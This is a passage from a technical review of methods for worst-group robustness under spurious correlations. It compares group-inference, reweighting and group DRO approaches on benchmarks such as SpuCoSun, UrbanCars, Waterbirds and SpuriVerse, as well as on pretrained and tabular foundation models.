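*Just Train Twice* (JTT), EIIL and SPARE infer groups from a briefly trained network, assuming that its predictions follow the shortcut at that stage. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), which introduced SPARE, reports that the groups separate within the first few epochs.

Suppose 150 of a class's 10,000 training images contradict the shortcut. If the first network follows the shortcut exactly, JTT's error set consists of those 150 images. But if the network has learned only part of the shortcut and a little about the class itself, it might misclassify 5% of the majority images and 60% of the minority images. The error set then contains about 490 majority images and 90 minority images, and the other 60 minority images get no extra weight.

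Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested this with two versions of a new dataset, SpuCoSun. The task is to classify photographs of places as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure scenes. They pasted a generated object, such as sports equipment for recreational scenes, in the centre of each photograph. The type of object matches the class in 98.5% of the training images. In the fast version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can also be a basketball or a tennis ball, so a network takes longer to learn the object category, though this is still easier to learn than the class.

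The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Joshi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and trained only its last layer. They tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. PDE (progressive data expansion) starts training on a small group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | Group labels for training | Slow shortcut | Fast shortcut |
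|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | none | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| JTT | none | 55.8 | 63.5 |
| SPARE | none | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| EIIL | none | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| SSA | validation set | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| DFR | validation set | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Group balancing | training set | 69.9 | 64.4 |
| Group DRO | training set | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| PDE | training set | 67.6 | 66.0 |

With the fast shortcut, JTT, SPARE and EIIL, which infer groups, averaged 64.7%, and the three methods with labelled training sets averaged 65.0%. With the slow shortcut, the inference methods averaged 61.3% and the other three 67.7%. Joshi and colleagues also found that the inference methods placed many minority examples in majority groups when the shortcut was slow, so true group labels would have fixed most of the problem.

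However, the whole decline comes from JTT and SPARE, while EIIL scored slightly higher with the slow shortcut. EIIL trails PDE by only 1.7 points on the slow version, although Joshi and colleagues describe it as far behind. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024), which introduced GIC, argues that methods that infer groups fall well behind those given true group labels because their inference is inaccurate. On SpuCoSun, they fall well behind only on the slow version.

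No method reached 70% with the slow shortcut, possibly because the pasted object can cover up to a quarter of the photograph. When Joshi and colleagues masked that area in every image, which removed the shortcut, ERM scored 71.3% on its worst group. That is only 1.4 points above group balancing, so the methods have less room for improvement than one would expect from their low scores.

The effect also depends on the network. With a CLIP vision transformer, SPARE scored 86.1% with the slow shortcut and 84.7% with the fast one, while EIIL scored 83.1% and 86.7%.

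Methods that infer groups also take more computation to tune, because each setting requires a new set of groups and a second training run. Joshi and colleagues estimate that tuning them takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning other methods. They suggest checking the inferred groups against the labelled validation set instead. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy, so a developer could discard poor settings before the second run.

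### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues also built SpuCoAnimals from 42,000 ImageNet training photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear against land and waterbirds against water, while small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for seven of the nine methods. The UrbanCars dataset has two shortcuts.

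| Method | Waterbirds (2 classes, 4 groups) | CelebA (2 classes, 4 groups) | UrbanCars (2 classes, 8 groups) | SpuCoAnimals (4 classes, 8 groups) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.4 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 61.6 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 |
| Group balancing | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
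| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 |

PDE's worst-group accuracy was at most 2.1 points below its average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The difference was 7.9 points on UrbanCars, 8.6 on SpuCoAnimals and 10.1 on SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups. Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods struggle more as the number of groups grows, although they acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways.

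Sampling error probably explains part of the trend. The UrbanCars test set has about 125 images per group. If a model were 90% accurate on every group, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and the lowest of the eight would on average be about 3.8 points below 90%. If a model were 78% accurate on all 16 groups of SpuCoSun, the lowest measured accuracy would on average be about 4.6 points below 78%. Nearly half of PDE's gap on these two datasets could therefore appear even if the model were equally accurate on every group.

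Joshi and colleagues report that group balancing beat group DRO on every dataset, but their results show it ahead on all except CelebA, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. On SpuCoSun, group DRO gave very different weights to equally large minority groups within the same class. They suspect that the model overfitted to the groups with the highest weights.

They also claim that with more classes, improving worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy more. The published SpuCoAnimals averages are weak evidence for this. Across the eight methods other than ERM, worst-group and average accuracy are negatively correlated only because of JTT. Among the other seven, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher average accuracy.

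PDE, group DRO and group balancing already used correct group labels for the whole training set, so better labels would not close the remaining gaps.

### Two shortcuts at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study two shortcuts together. Each image shows a car, a background and a second object, and the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the object each match the class in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Of the 4,000 training images per class, about 3,610 therefore have two matching cues, 380 have one and ten have none. Class balancing explained much of the gain from JTT and DFR on other datasets, but it can't help here because the classes are already the same size.

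The benchmark measures how far accuracy falls below its level on data like the training data when only the background is misleading, only the object is, or both are. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that mitigating one shortcut increased reliance on the other. They called this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ran several methods on UrbanCars again with a ResNet-50:

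- ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%.
- JTT closed the gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. Its worst-group accuracy still rose to 71.2%.
- Group DRO reached 80.5% and DFR 86.9%, both with group labels.
- Alavi's method, PEEL, edits the training images so that neither the background nor the object predicts the class. It reached 94.1%, and a version that selected the same edits from the model's mistakes closed all three gaps.

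JTT therefore showed the whac-a-mole pattern, although it raised worst-group accuracy considerably. PEEL's result depended on exact edits, which are possible because UrbanCars images are assembled from separate parts. With edits from an image generator, PEEL's worst-group accuracy was 72.0%.

Alavi also tested removing one shortcut at a time, on a version of Waterbirds with a misleading watermark as well as a misleading background. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

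A simple model explains how both things can happen. If a cue agrees with the label with probability $p$, its strength is $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A linear classifier with enough data adds up the strengths of the cues:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j.$$

The sums run over the shortcuts, and the classifier is correct when $M$ is positive. If the core feature agrees with the label 88% of the time and each shortcut does so 95% of the time, their strengths are 1.99 and 2.94. When only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out, so $M = 1.99$ and the classifier is right. Randomising the background gives $M = 1.99 - 2.94 = -0.95$, and the classifier is wrong. When both shortcuts are misleading, randomising the background raises $M$ from −3.90 to −0.95. In this model, removing a shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy, but it can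 make the classifier wrong on a group it previously got right.

The classifier gives the object the same weight before and after, but it makes new mistakes because the background no longer compensates for a misleading object. A wider gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a network relies more on the remaining shortcut, which is what Li, Evtimov and colleagues infer from it. Alavi's results with deep networks mostly follow the predicted directions. The paper is a recent preprint, and Alavi discloses using AI tools to develop the proofs and design the experiments.

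Tuning also affects how serious the problem looks. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 settings per method on UrbanCars and got worst-group accuracies that were on average 23% higher, and up to 37% higher, than those Li, Evtimov and colleagues had reported. Joshi's ERM model scored 56.8%, compared with 20.0% for Alavi's.

Labels for only one of the attributes would not have fixed the problem. If a developer balances the four groups defined by class and background, the object still matches the class in about 95% of the images in each group. Labels for both attributes help much more, but they can't make up for missing examples. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four shortcuts, each matching the class 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number with all four shortcuts misleading is 0.05. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of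 34.4% and DFR reached 43.6%, while PEEL reached 71.3% by creating the missing combinations.

### Groups based on the wrong attribute

A chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex than the other, and balancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work found that the model had used chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, and that these were not equally common in X-rays of men and women.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation in four datasets. Each has a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute that is not itself a shortcut:

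| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | even or odd | background colour | digit colour |
| CheXpert X-rays | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | smiling |
| CivilComments | toxicity | mention of gender | mention of religion |

The spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of training examples for one value of the second attribute and in 80% for the other. In the X-rays, for example, a model that relies on pacemakers will be more accurate for one sex on data like the training data. The test set contains all eight combinations of the label and the two attributes in equal numbers.

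Alloula and colleagues kept the data and hyperparameters fixed and changed only the groups. They compared 15 ways of defining groups for group DRO and for sampling equally from each group. They also tested 12 ways for two methods that change the network: DomainInd, which gives each group its own last layer, and CFair, which aligns the features of different groups.

Group DRO and equal sampling helped only when the groups combined the spurious attribute with the label, in some cases improving the area under the ROC curve by more than 0.07. Groupings based on the second attribute, the label alone, the spurious attribute alone or random assignment mostly did worse than ERM, by up to 0.08. The network-based methods, which don't include the label in their groups, usually did best when the groups followed the spurious attribute. Grouping by the second attribute lowered CFair's result on the digits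 by 0.14 and was harmful in 10 of 16 experiments across all four methods and datasets.

Alloula and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for each value of the second attribute. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies in per cent and the gap between them in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets. Results are averaged over the four datasets and, except for ERM, over group DRO and equal sampling.

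| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 (2.5) | 6.4 |
| Random | 69.3 (2.0) | 7.5 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 (2.4) | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9 (1.6) | 7.4 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9 (2.0) | 3.2 |
| Spurious attribute and label, half the group labels wrong | 74.1 (1.6) | 5.6 |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2 (1.3) | 2.0 |

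A developer who sees a difference between men and women might therefore reduce it more by grouping on pacemakers than by grouping on sex. Here the evidence for improvement is much stronger than the evidence for harm, because the bad groupings are only about one point below ERM, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of ERM's 6.4-point gap comes from the digits, and the gap was below one point on CelebA and CivilComments.

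To explain the differences, Alloula and colleagues calculate how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test mix. If $p_k$ is the share of combination $k$ after reweighting, the published values correspond to

$$D = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log\frac{1/8}{p_k},$$

which is zero when all eight combinations are equally common. The original data have $D = 0.527$. Equal sampling by spurious attribute and label lowers this to 0.113, and adding the second attribute lowers it to zero. The better a grouping could restore the test mix, the better the models did, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in strength. But most groupings have a $D$ of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlations mainly reflect the difference between two clusters.

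Grouping by the second attribute leaves $D$ at 0.527 because the attribute's two values are already equally common in the training data. Sampling the groups equally therefore gives the same mix as ERM, so a change in mix can't explain any harm. Alloula and colleagues suggest, when discussing random groups, that the mitigation methods train less well than ERM on the same data. The experiment shows no benefit from these groupings, but it doesn't show what balancing by sex would do when one sex is rarer.

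Adding the second attribute to a good grouping helps because balancing by spurious attribute and label removes the shortcut overall, but not within each value of the second attribute. In Alloula and colleagues' symmetric design, the spurious attribute still matches the label in 73% of examples with one value of the second attribute and in only 36% of those with the other. Alloula and colleagues give a different reason, that this balancing makes the second attribute correlate with the label, but that doesn't happen in this design.

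Imperfect group labels do much less harm than irrelevant ones. Performance declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but group DRO and equal sampling still beat ERM even when half of them were wrong. Sagawa and colleagues also reported a favourable result for group DRO with imperfect groups in 2019. The two findings are consistent if the imperfect groups still carry information about the shortcut. Suppose a developer lacks labels for the spurious attribute and uses a substitute that agrees with it 90% of the time. In Alloula and colleagues' data, balancing by substitute and label would reduce the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label from 87.5% to about 71%, while balancing by the true attribute would reduce it to 50%.

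Better group labels would have fixed this failure completely, provided the developer knew which attribute to label. Splitting the groups more finely had no significant effect in these experiments, so Alloula and colleagues suggest using finer groups when the cause is uncertain. The UrbanCars results are a reason for caution if the finer groups become very small.

### A minority group whose contents change

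Group DRO can fail even with correct group labels if the examples within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* adds some uncertainty about each group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\!\left[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert \,\le\, \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\right].$$

Here $z(x)$ is the feature vector of an input just before the last layer, and $q_g$ are the group weights, as in group DRO. The inner maximum replaces these features with the nearby point $z'$ that has the highest loss. The distance allowed for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment by Sagawa and colleagues also depended on $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, but it added a constant to each group's loss instead of moving individual examples.

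At each step, the algorithm draws an example and moves its features a short way in the direction that increases the loss. If they end up beyond the allowed distance, it pulls them back to that limit. It then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does.

The paper tests this by changing one minority group between training and testing in each of three datasets. In Colored MNIST, the group's digits are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training but all wear them in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after the change. LISA trains on blends of examples, and DFR here refits the last layer on training data.

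| Method | Digits, original | Digits, changed | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 65.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 | 28.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 | 65.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

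All five methods lost accuracy on the digits and on CelebA, where the existing methods fell by 28.7 to 34.7 points. The hierarchical method had the highest accuracy on all three changed datasets. Its lead on Waterbirds was only two points, and it still lost 18.3 points on CelebA. The CelebA scores are probably noisy, since the original test set contains only 180 blond men.

Group DRO appears to improve when the waterbirds on land are changed to seabirds. The paper attributes this to label errors in the original Waterbirds data, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. Correcting the labels removed more than a third of group DRO's worst-group errors on the original task, bringing its score to 94.1%. Compared with that score, the change to seabirds lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points.

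Better group labels would not have helped with the changed groups. Even with a separate label for glasses, group DRO could not have upweighted blond men with glasses, because the training set contained none.

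## Large pretrained models on the same tests

Most of the image networks so far were pretrained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Newer networks are pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, which probably include plenty of waterbirds on land. If shortcuts come from narrow data, broader pretraining might remove them.

### More pretraining data before fine-tuning

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned networks from different starting points, with group labels available for training and model selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and SWAG is a dataset of Instagram photographs with their hashtags. The last two rows are image encoders from CLIP models, which learned to match images with captions.

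| Network | Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | NICO++, ERM | CheXpert, ERM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 76.5 | 90.2 | 25.0 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 74.5 | 90.2 | 40.0 | 51.4 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2 | 80.4 | 20.0 | 40.4 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9 | 87.2 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
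| ViT-B | SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| ViT-B | OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 40.4 | 78.2 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B | LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 39.6 | 75.5 | 33.3 | 49.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied pretraining data seem to increase worst-group accuracy. The transformers with supervised pretraining support this. Switching from ImageNet-1K to SWAG raised their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 31.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 7.1 points when DFR retrained the last layer. The ImageNet-1K transformer had therefore already learned a good deal about the birds, and broader pretraining mainly made ordinary fine-tuning more likely to use that information.

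The other results in the table are less encouraging. The ResNet-50 improved with more data on NICO++ but not on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, the SWAG transformer is only 6.2 points ahead of the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and it trails the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from such a ResNet-50 with ERM. The two CLIP encoders were pretrained on hundreds of times as many images as the ImageNet-1K transformer but did worse on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning may have damaged them. SubpopBench lists learning rates of 0.0001 and above for ResNets, and if the transformers used the same range, the updates could have been large enough to overwrite much of what CLIP had learned.

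More pretraining text didn't improve worst-group accuracy on CivilComments either. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and was pretrained on far more text, but with ERM it reached 63.1%, compared with 66.2% for BERT. GPT-2, which was pretrained on web pages, reached 14.7%.

### CLIP without further training

CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification. The developer writes a short caption for each class, and the model picks the caption whose representation is closest to that of the image. The Waterbirds training set does not affect the result.

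*SegDebias* (2025) reports zero-shot results for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, the model's accuracy was 84.4% on average and 45.3% on the worst group. On CelebA, it was 87.6% and 72.8%. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is lower than that of every ERM-trained ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison of baselines, where the lowest was 60.0%. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is higher than most of those baselines, but lower than the 79.7% reported by Idrissi and colleagues.

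The difference may arise because the two shortcuts have different origins. A network trained on CelebA learns from its labels that blond men are rare, but zero-shot CLIP never sees those labels. The correlation between bird type and background that Sagawa and colleagues built into the Waterbirds training set also exists in ordinary photographs, so CLIP could have learned it from the web. The captions may add to the problem, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds and could match the scenery as well as the bird.

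Several methods correct CLIP's predictions without retraining it. The method in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 32.3 points across several CLIP models. *SegDebias* reports the highest worst-group accuracy in its comparison on both Waterbirds and CelebA, with a slight loss of average accuracy on CelebA. The paper attributes this loss partly to blond women, who it says make up 49% of the test set. According to the group counts, blond women make up 12% of the test set and women who are not blond make up 49%.

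*Compositionality with Primitives* (October 2026) still describes pretrained image-text models as sensitive to spurious correlations. Its method separates the object in an image from the other components and classifies by the object part alone, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The gains were largest for MERU and HyCoCLIP, two models that represent images and text in a curved space.

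Training on labelled data helps CLIP much more reliably if the method also corrects for the groups. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), automatic feature reweighting on a CLIP ConvNeXt network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The same method reached 90.4% in 2023 with an ImageNet ResNet-50, so the stronger pretrained model brought no visible advantage. SubpopBench's pretraining experiments did not include CelebA, so they provide no comparable result for fine-tuned CLIP on that dataset.

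### Which correlations to test

Researchers can check which groups were rare in training for a classifier trained on Waterbirds, but not for a model pretrained on the web, because nobody has sorted its pretraining data into groups. The pretrained model may score well on Waterbirds only because the web contains many pictures of ducks on grass, and it could still rely on shortcuts that the benchmark doesn't include.

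Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from the mistakes of a large model and looked for the correlations behind them. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, and it answered 11,225 incorrectly. They then narrowed these down:

1. GPT-4o judged whether a spurious correlation explained each error and named the misleading feature. This left 1,717 questions.
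2. Two members of the team checked the explanations and kept 194.
3. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The team kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max did at least 30 points worse on the pictures with the feature. This left 124.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day, and the model's answer is that it is raining. The two most common categories were a visually dominant object that draws attention away from the object in question (37.1%) and objects that often appear together (33.1%).

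The team tested 15 models on the original questions, on the synthetic pictures with the misleading feature, and on 1,240 random questions from the source benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy for seven of the models.

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic, with misleading feature | Random questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
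| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score was built into the test, because the team chose questions it had answered incorrectly. Other models probably do poorly on many of the same questions, whether or not the misleading features are the cause. The comparison with random questions therefore exaggerates the effect of those features.

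A fairer comparison would use the synthetic pictures without the feature, but the main results don't include them. The last filter did use them, but with only ten pictures of each kind. A model that answers 60% correctly with or without the feature would still show a 30-point drop about 13% of the time by chance, and at least one of three independent models would do so about a third of the time. The pass rate was 64%, so many of the 124 correlations are probably real, but some may not be.

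Warning the models about spurious features helped. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and answer without using them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on random questions fell by only 1.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the original questions to 25.0%. Small differences in these results may not be meaningful, because Llama 3.2 11B scored 42.6% on the synthetic pictures in the main test but 29.8% with direct prompting in this one.

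The team also fine-tuned two of the smaller models and tested them on types of correlation absent from the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, original questions | Llama 3.2 11B, random questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, original questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, random questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
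| Original questions | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic pictures with the feature | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic pictures and random questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore distractions in general. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since it is wrong in every synthetic training picture. That would also explain why they lost 14 to 17 points on random questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. *Just Train Twice* went wrong in a similar way on Waterbirds with flipped labels.

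All 15 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to 2026 models. SpuriVerse doesn't test group DRO, *Just Train Twice* or DFR on any of them. The evidence for those methods comes mostly from ResNet-50, BERT and similar networks fine-tuned for a single task. Neither SpuriVerse nor SubpopBench tests a large language model on MultiNLI or CivilComments, so neither shows whether such models still treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

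### Generating minority examples

Pretrained models can also help to fix a small classifier. An image generator that has seen ducks on grass can supply pictures that the training set lacks. *SAGE*, the cluster-based method from September 2026, does this without group labels. (An unrelated method from 2025, also called *SAGE*, chooses text prompts for CLIP.)

The clusters come from CLIP features, separately for each class, and the paper fine-tunes the generator Stable Diffusion with a new word for each cluster. It merges clusters whose words end up with similar meanings. If $N_m$ is the number of training images in merged cluster $m$, the generator draws that cluster with probability

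$$P(m) \propto \frac{1}{N_m}.$$

A cluster of 25 images thus gets 40 times as many new images as a cluster of 1,000. *SAGE* generates as many images as the training set contains, trains a ResNet-50 on the two sets combined, and then refits the last layer on its balanced synthetic set.

The paper tests the two uses of synthetic images separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the balanced set, the result is from the best of the three sizes tried.

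| Training and refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM on real images | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Added pictures from an ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| Added pictures from rare clusters | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Real images, last layer refitted on synthetic set | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Both | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Adding more images alone did not help on Waterbirds or CelebA, and adding images from rare clusters gave modest gains. Refitting the last layer accounted for most of the improvement on those two datasets. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy ranged from 62.6% to 73.4% depending on the size of the balanced set, and a developer without group labels would find it hard to tell which size is best.

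The paper reports that on CelebA the synthetic set beats a balanced set of real images, 82.6% to 62.8%. However, each figure comes from a single fit of the last layer, without the penalty and repeated sampling that DFR normally uses. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% with real images.

The evidence that the clusters capture the spurious attribute is also weaker than it seems for Waterbirds. There, 93.7% of images have the most common background in their cluster, but because the paper clusters each type of bird separately, even clusters that ignored the background would reach at least 86%. On CelebA, the corresponding figures are 98.2% and 58%, which is much stronger evidence. In the version of MetaShift used in these experiments, the test images show cats and dogs with shelves, which never appear in the training images, so the result reflects performance on an attribute absent from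 training rather than under a change in group proportions.

### A worst-group objective for tabular models

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, apply group DRO directly to a pretrained model. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN learns from many tables in advance. To make predictions on a new table, it takes the labelled rows as *context* and compares each new row with them. The probability of a class is the total attention on context rows with that label:

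$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \alpha_i(x), \qquad \alpha_i(x) \propto \exp\!\big(k_i^\top (u \odot s(u))\big).$$

Here $k_i$ is a vector for context row $i$, $u$ is a vector for the new row, and the small network $s$ scales each entry of $u$. The prediction is thus a weighted vote of the context rows, in which rows from common groups can outweigh the others.

Kim and colleagues simulated a table in which two majority groups made up 90% of the rows, and TabPFN's worst-group accuracy on it was about 31%. For a typical minority row, 23% of the attention went to context rows from its own group, compared with 97% for a typical majority row.

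The paper's method, DR-TFM, retrains only $s$, which has 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model). It clusters the rows within each class by TabPFN's features, treats the clusters as groups and minimises the worst group's loss. It also uses these estimated groups to decide when to stop training, so it needs no true group labels. In the simulation, the minority rows' attention to their own group rose to 56%.

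A second version replaces the groups with subsets of the context. It collects the original model's predictions from each subset and trains against the least favourable mixture of them, while allowing small changes in the features. The table compares both versions with other methods on five standard datasets and on income prediction in three US states. GEORGE also clusters learned features and runs group DRO, but it trains its own network. Accuracies are percentages, and "mean" is the average of the group accuracies.

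| Method | Five datasets, worst group | Five datasets, mean | Income, same state, worst group | Income, new state, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 46.0 | 72.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| GEORGE | 62.9 | 72.7 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN | 47.9 | 73.8 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0 | 73.9 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| DR-TFM, groups | 72.6 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| DR-TFM, subsets | 69.3 | 79.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

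The gain on the five datasets comes from the training objective. Retraining the same 8,320 parameters with the average loss gave 47.3%, and retraining the whole model with the worst-group loss gave 69.0%.

Some of the gain may come from balancing the classes. In the dataset of shopping sessions, for example, about 85% of visits end without a purchase, and forming groups within each class gives the rarer class more weight. But adaptation also improved worst-group accuracy in the simulation, where the classes were equally common. The mean in the table weights all groups equally, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy adaptation loses on data like the training data.

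DR-TFM did not help everywhere. For people in Massachusetts, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, and the group version of DR-TFM lowered it to 70.9%, while the subset version lowered it to 72.8%. Averaged over the five datasets, the group version also improved four other tabular models, including TabPFN-3.5, by 15.0 to 22.2 points. These models are current, but TabPFN has about 52 million parameters, far fewer than the multimodal models in SpuriVerse.
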